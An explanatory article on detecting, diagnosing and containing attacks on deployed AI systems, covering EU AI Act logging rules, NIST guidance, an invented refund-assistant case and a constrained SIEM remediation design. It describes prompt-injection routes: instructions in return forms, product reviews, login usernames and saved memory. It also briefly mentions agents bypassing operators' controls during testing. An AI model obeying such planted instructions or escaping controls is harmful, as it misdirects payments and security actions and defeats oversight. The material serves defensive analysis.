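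The Act lists four types of attack: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. It also lists "model flaws", a term broad enough to cover many other weaknesses. It doesn't name prompt injection, but an injected instruction arguably fits its description of adversarial examples as inputs designed to make the model err.

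Jailbreaks are a harder case because the person typing one usually has a valid account, and so may not count as an "unauthorised third party". The phrase "where appropriate" is also open to argument. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems in this article and in the separate cybersecurity rule for general-purpose models.

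### Which systems it covers, and when

The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the main high-risk areas, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts is also high-risk.

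Many of the systems attacked in earlier examples are probably outside these categories. An assistant that summarizes office mail isn't high-risk just because it can leak a contract. A camera that rejects faulty parts on a production line probably isn't high-risk either, unless its failure would endanger people or property. A tool that ranks job applicants is covered, and an applicant could attack it by hiding an instruction in a résumé.

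Article 15 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. Article 15 now applies from December 2, 2027 to systems in the listed areas, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The lawmakers attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed, so they won't move automatically if the standards are late again.

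Systems already on the market before the rules apply to them have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that first sells a résumé-ranking tool to private employers in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design without any means of detecting attacks. The exemption also gives the company a reason to leave a weakness alone if repairing it would change the design significantly.

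The standard meant to fill in the details is still a draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives its scope, which repeats the list of measures and attacks in Article 15(5) almost word for word. A company building a monitor also needs to know which events to log, how many attacks the monitor should catch and how soon someone has to respond. The Commission must also publish guidance on plans for monitoring systems after their sale, with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027, three months before the first deadline.

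### What the law requires companies to record

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. For most systems, the rule doesn't specify which fields to record, so the provider of a résumé-ranking tool, for example, has to decide whether to keep the text of each résumé.

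The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police list. Logs for these systems must include at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This minimum is poorly suited to detecting evasion, because if someone wears a printed pattern that stops the system recognizing them, there is no match and the rule doesn't require the picture to be kept.

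Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, companies that use a high-risk system, which the Act calls deployers, must monitor it and keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If they have reason to think that normal use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities "without undue delay".

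Suspension is the bluntest form of containment. It may be acceptable for the résumé-ranking tool, because staff can read résumés themselves for a week. A hospital or a power company may find it much harder to stop using a system.

### Voluntary guides

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from NIST, is more detailed than the Act but voluntary. It ranks security goals from 1, the highest priority, to 3.

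The draft ranks both logging and monitoring a system's inputs and outputs for attacks as 1. It recommends logging settings such as detection thresholds along with the usual events, which would let an investigator tell whether a detector missed an attack or somebody had set its threshold too high. A lower-ranked recommendation is to log AI systems' traffic separately, so that analysts can quickly see whether a person or an AI system started an activity.

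Diagnosis also gets a 1, though the draft mostly acknowledges that new expertise, tools and methods may be needed. Estimating how far an incident has spread gets only a 3, with the comment that standard practices apply. That seems too low, because standard practice is to trace connections between machines, while a hijacked assistant may do its damage through payments, messages and notes saved for later conversations.

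The draft also finds nothing specific to AI in how a company should monitor an outside provider. But a company that rents a model may not learn that the provider has changed it.

A year after NIST published the draft, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* lists it under a new name and as still under review. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term a recent executive order requires US agencies to use for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

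NIST also plans to revise its main incident response guide, and related work could lead to changes in its log management guide. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes NIST's warning that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI.

In October 2026 NIST and two other US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for a narrower problem, agents that bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. One is to confirm that containment has worked before the agents resume. This addresses a mistake OpenAI made in July, when it restarted its hacking tests and its agents were back on the internet a day later.

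ETSI, a European standards organization, has published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI based on a British government code of practice. Operators who adopt it must log system and user actions and prepare incident and recovery plans. It also recommends analyzing the logs for anomalies. The standard isn't limited to high-risk systems, but it is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

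The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has published a voluntary incident response framework that adapts the usual steps to AI. The records it covers include prompts, tool use and changes to an assistant's memory, which are closer to what an investigator needs than anything Article 12 specifies.

### One wrong refund and four possible causes

An invented case shows why those records matter. An online shop's assistant looks up orders, reads the returns policy and issues refunds. Customers who return something after more than 30 days get half the price back. A customer returns an €80 jacket after 40 days, and the assistant refunds €80 instead of €40. Staff then find a dozen similar cases.

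At least four causes could produce the same wrong amount. The price service may have started sending bad data, making the jacket appear to have cost €160, half of which is €80. A new version of the model may ignore the 30-day rule. Someone may have edited the policy document to promise full refunds for 60 days. Or the customer may have written in the return form that the assistant must treat this refund as already approved in full.

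| Record | Changed data source | Faulty update | Poisoned document | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price returned by the order lookup | €160 | €80 | €80 | €80 |
| Model version | Unchanged | New on Monday | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Policy text retrieved | Correct | Correct | Altered | Correct |
| Customer's note | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary | Contains an instruction |
| Amount sent to the refund tool | €80 | €80 | €80 | €80 |
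| Policy decision | Allowed, under €100 | Allowed, under €100 | Allowed, under €100 | Allowed, under €100 |

A log that held only the last two rows would show that the assistant overpaid, but not why. OpenTelemetry's default settings wouldn't help much more. They would record the model's name but leave out messages, tool arguments and tool results, so the shop would have neither the price nor the text the assistant read.

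With the full record, an investigator can look for differences between a wrong refund and a correct one from the week before. The investigator can also check which customers got wrong refunds, since bad price data affects everyone who bought the item, while instructions in return forms affect only the customers who wrote them.

The table simplifies what a real investigation would involve. An attacker could have altered a policy, or an employee could have opened the wrong file and changed it by mistake, and the altered text would look the same either way. To tell which happened, the shop needs the document's editing history and the login records of whoever changed it. It needs the same records for the price data.

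Two causes can also combine. Customers may have been writing such instructions for months without success until Monday's update made the model more likely to follow them. The start date would then suggest that the update was the cause, and going back to the old version would stop the wrong refunds, but the shop might never find out that customers were attacking the assistant.

Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that an injected instruction can also persist in a system's memory. Suppose the assistant saves notes about customers, and in August a customer got it to note that they always receive full refunds. The customer's messages in November would then contain nothing suspicious. The investigator would need a record of what the assistant remembered, when it saved the note, and which conversation the note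 came from. If the shop deletes its logs after 30 days, the log of the August conversation would be gone by November.

### Why replaying the request may not reproduce the error

Programmers often confirm the cause of a failure in ordinary software by repeating the input that led to it. This is less reliable with an assistant because the model usually picks each word partly at random. Even with that randomness turned off, rounding differences on the provider's computers can change an answer.

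By Wednesday, someone may also have corrected the policy document, the search may retrieve different text, and the provider may have replaced the model without changing its name. To repeat Tuesday's request properly, the shop needs saved copies of everything the assistant read, including the earlier turns of the conversation. It has to disconnect the refund tool first, or each test may refund the customer again.

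If an instruction works with probability q on each independent try, the chance of seeing at least one wrong refund in n replays is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.2, a single replay reproduces the error only 20% of the time, so the shop can learn very little from a clean first replay. In 20 replays, the error appears at least once about 99% of the time.

Replays are more informative when the investigator changes one thing at a time. If 20 runs with the customer's note produce eight wrong refunds and 20 runs without it produce none, the note is very probably the cause. Asking the assistant why it paid €80 is a much weaker test. Its explanation may be plausible but false, or the attacker may have instructed it to hide the real reason, as in the EchoLeak email.

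### Means of containment

The shop should start limiting its losses before this investigation is finished. It has several options, which differ a lot in how much they burden honest customers.

| Measure | What it can stop | What legitimate users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Limit a client's requests | Repeated attempts from one account or address | Heavy users wait, as does anyone sharing the address |
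| End the session | Instructions in the current conversation | The customer has to start again |
| Withdraw the refund tool | Further payments by the assistant, whatever the cause | Every refund waits for an employee |
| Clear stored memory | Instructions saved in earlier conversations | The assistant forgets preferences and open cases |
| Roll back the model | Errors that arrived with the update | Improvements and security fixes made since |
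| Change credentials | Further use of stolen keys or tokens | Programs with the old credentials fail until someone updates them |
| Shut down the assistant | Everything the assistant does | The whole service |

The measure that works depends largely on how the attacker reaches the system. Natanzi and Tang match rate limits to attackers who type prompts themselves, and source labels and restricted permissions to attackers who plant text for a model to retrieve. If someone has altered the policy document, the requests to the assistant may all come from honest customers, so limiting them would not stop the attack.

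Withdrawing the refund tool is a sensible first step because it works against all four causes. But if the shop makes 2,000 refunds a day and each takes an employee five minutes, replacing the tool would take 21 people working eight-hour days.

A narrower measure is to have ordinary software calculate each refund from the order and the policy, and hold any refund where the assistant's amount differs. Researchers have built versions of this check for agents, which run before tool calls. If 3% of refunds fail the check, staff have five hours of reviewing a day. The check would miss the bad price data, however, because the assistant correctly calculated €80 as half of €160.

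Clearing the memory or ending a session can destroy the evidence needed for diagnosis, so the shop should copy both first. None of these measures recovers money the assistant has already paid out.

### Why there is often no patch

If bad data or an altered document caused the problem, the shop can fix it by restoring the correct version. Rolling back the model works if the update introduced the error, but the old model may well follow an injected instruction too.

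Megas and colleagues acknowledge in the NIST draft that if earlier versions of a model share a weakness, creating and deploying a resistant one may be "non-trivial". A programmer can correct the line of code behind an ordinary software flaw, but a model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions is spread over billions of learned numbers. Retraining is still an uncertain substitute for a patch, as it was in 2020, when researchers who interviewed 28 organizations listed patching among the gaps they found. Most companies that rent a model can't retrain it, and the provider may have withdrawn the earlier version they want to restore.

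Companies can often repair the software around the model, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak. The shop could let its ordinary software set the amount of every refund and leave the assistant to explain the result to the customer. The model would be just as easy to fool, but fooling it would no longer change the refund.

The word "resolve" in Article 15(5) is therefore awkward, because a provider can detect and respond to an attack on a language model but may be unable to fix the underlying weakness. Regulators will probably have to accept measures that limit the damage, which the phrase "where appropriate" allows them to do.

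### Automated response and how to abuse it

Software can apply most of the measures in the table within a second. At the NIST workshop behind the planned guidance, participants warned that automated attacks and failing agents may move faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk.

Speed also makes mistakes spread faster. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm that a response would prevent, and C the cost of interrupting someone innocent. Ignoring what a true alarm costs to handle, responding automatically is worthwhile when

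pH > (1 − p)C, or H/C > (1 − p)/p.

The best detector in PIDS-Bench had a precision of 7% when one request in 1,000 was an attack. At that precision, a response is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents when the alarm is real is more than 13 times the harm it causes an innocent user when the alarm is false. Holding a refund for an hour meets this test if it prevents a €40 loss and causes a customer annoyance worth €1. Shutting down the assistant to prevent the same loss fails because the shutdown costs €500 an hour.

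An attacker can also set off the response on purpose. Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a username can lock that user out. The shop's assistant could have the same problem if it reads product reviews and the shop's software ends any session in which a detector finds an injected instruction. If an attacker posted a review containing a blatant instruction, the software would cut off every customer who asked about that product, and a better detector would make this attack more reliable.

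The shop can reduce the danger by responding as narrowly as possible, here by removing the review and letting the session continue. It can also make automatic blocks expire, limit how many the software may impose in an hour, and leave irreversible actions to a person.

### An approved list of remedies

Some companies now use language models to read security alarms and propose responses. These models also read logs, which can contain text written by attackers. For example, a server commonly records the user name in a failed login, so an attacker can enter instructions for the model as the user name. An attack on an ordinary computer can then become a prompt injection against the system that is supposed to contain the attack.

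Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, describe a design that limits what such a model can do. The model picks from a fixed list of remedies: block an internet address, stop a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or run a script prepared in advance. It also supplies the target, such as the address to block, but never writes a command.

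Ordinary software then makes three checks.

1. The remedy has to be on the list.
2. The target has to have the right form. An address must look like an address, for example.
3. The finished command, which the software builds from a template, may use only permitted programs and can't contain characters that would add a further command.

The software limits how many actions it takes in each cycle and waits before repeating one against the same target, so a burst of alarms can't trigger an unlimited number of blocks. It also records each command with the model's reasons and the result, which helps investigators.

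A second layer screens the model's input and output, and is meant to separate log lines that describe an attack from lines that contain instructions for the model. Koutidis and colleagues tested it with 1,000 harmless log lines and 200 harmful prompts disguised as log entries. The model alone recognized 25% of the harmful prompts. With screening, the system caught 94.5% and wrongly blocked one harmless line. Given one error in 1,000 harmless lines, the true rate of wrongly blocked lines could still be as high as about 0.5%.

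In some ways, the test is easier than a real attack would be. The prompts came from public collections of requests for harmful content, so most weren't written to make a security system block the wrong computer. The harmless lines were ordinary logs, but other detectors have done worst on harmless text that resembles an attack. The test also didn't include an adaptive attacker.

Screening is slow because a harmless line needs three model calls in a row. The median time rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. Adding a small model to clear the easy cases first cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but the share of harmful prompts caught fell to 58%. The full screening is too slow to run before every login, though it may be fast enough to detect an intruder who needs hours to move through a network.

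The team also fed the system 54 staged alarms from three kinds of break-in, and the model proposed 41 actions. It did well on password guessing, proposing 36 times to block the attacker's address. For a malicious process, it picked the wrong target, in a form that the software's check would have rejected. For a misused account, it should have disabled the user but four times proposed blocking an internet address instead. The software would have allowed this because blocking an address is on the list, but the attacker could have logged in again from another address.

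The approved list therefore keeps the model from running arbitrary commands, but it doesn't ensure that the remedy is right. Checking the format of an address doesn't show whether it belongs to an attacker or a supplier, so someone who persuades the model to block a supplier can cause an outage with a valid command.

In the test, every proposal waited for a person's approval, and the software carried out none of them. The proposals took 19 to 58 seconds to appear, so the approver would often cause more of the delay than the model. Koutidis and colleagues recommend keeping a person in the loop or adding a delay before each action. The approver would still need a list of the company's own and its partners' addresses, because a request to block a supplier looks just like a request to block an intruder.
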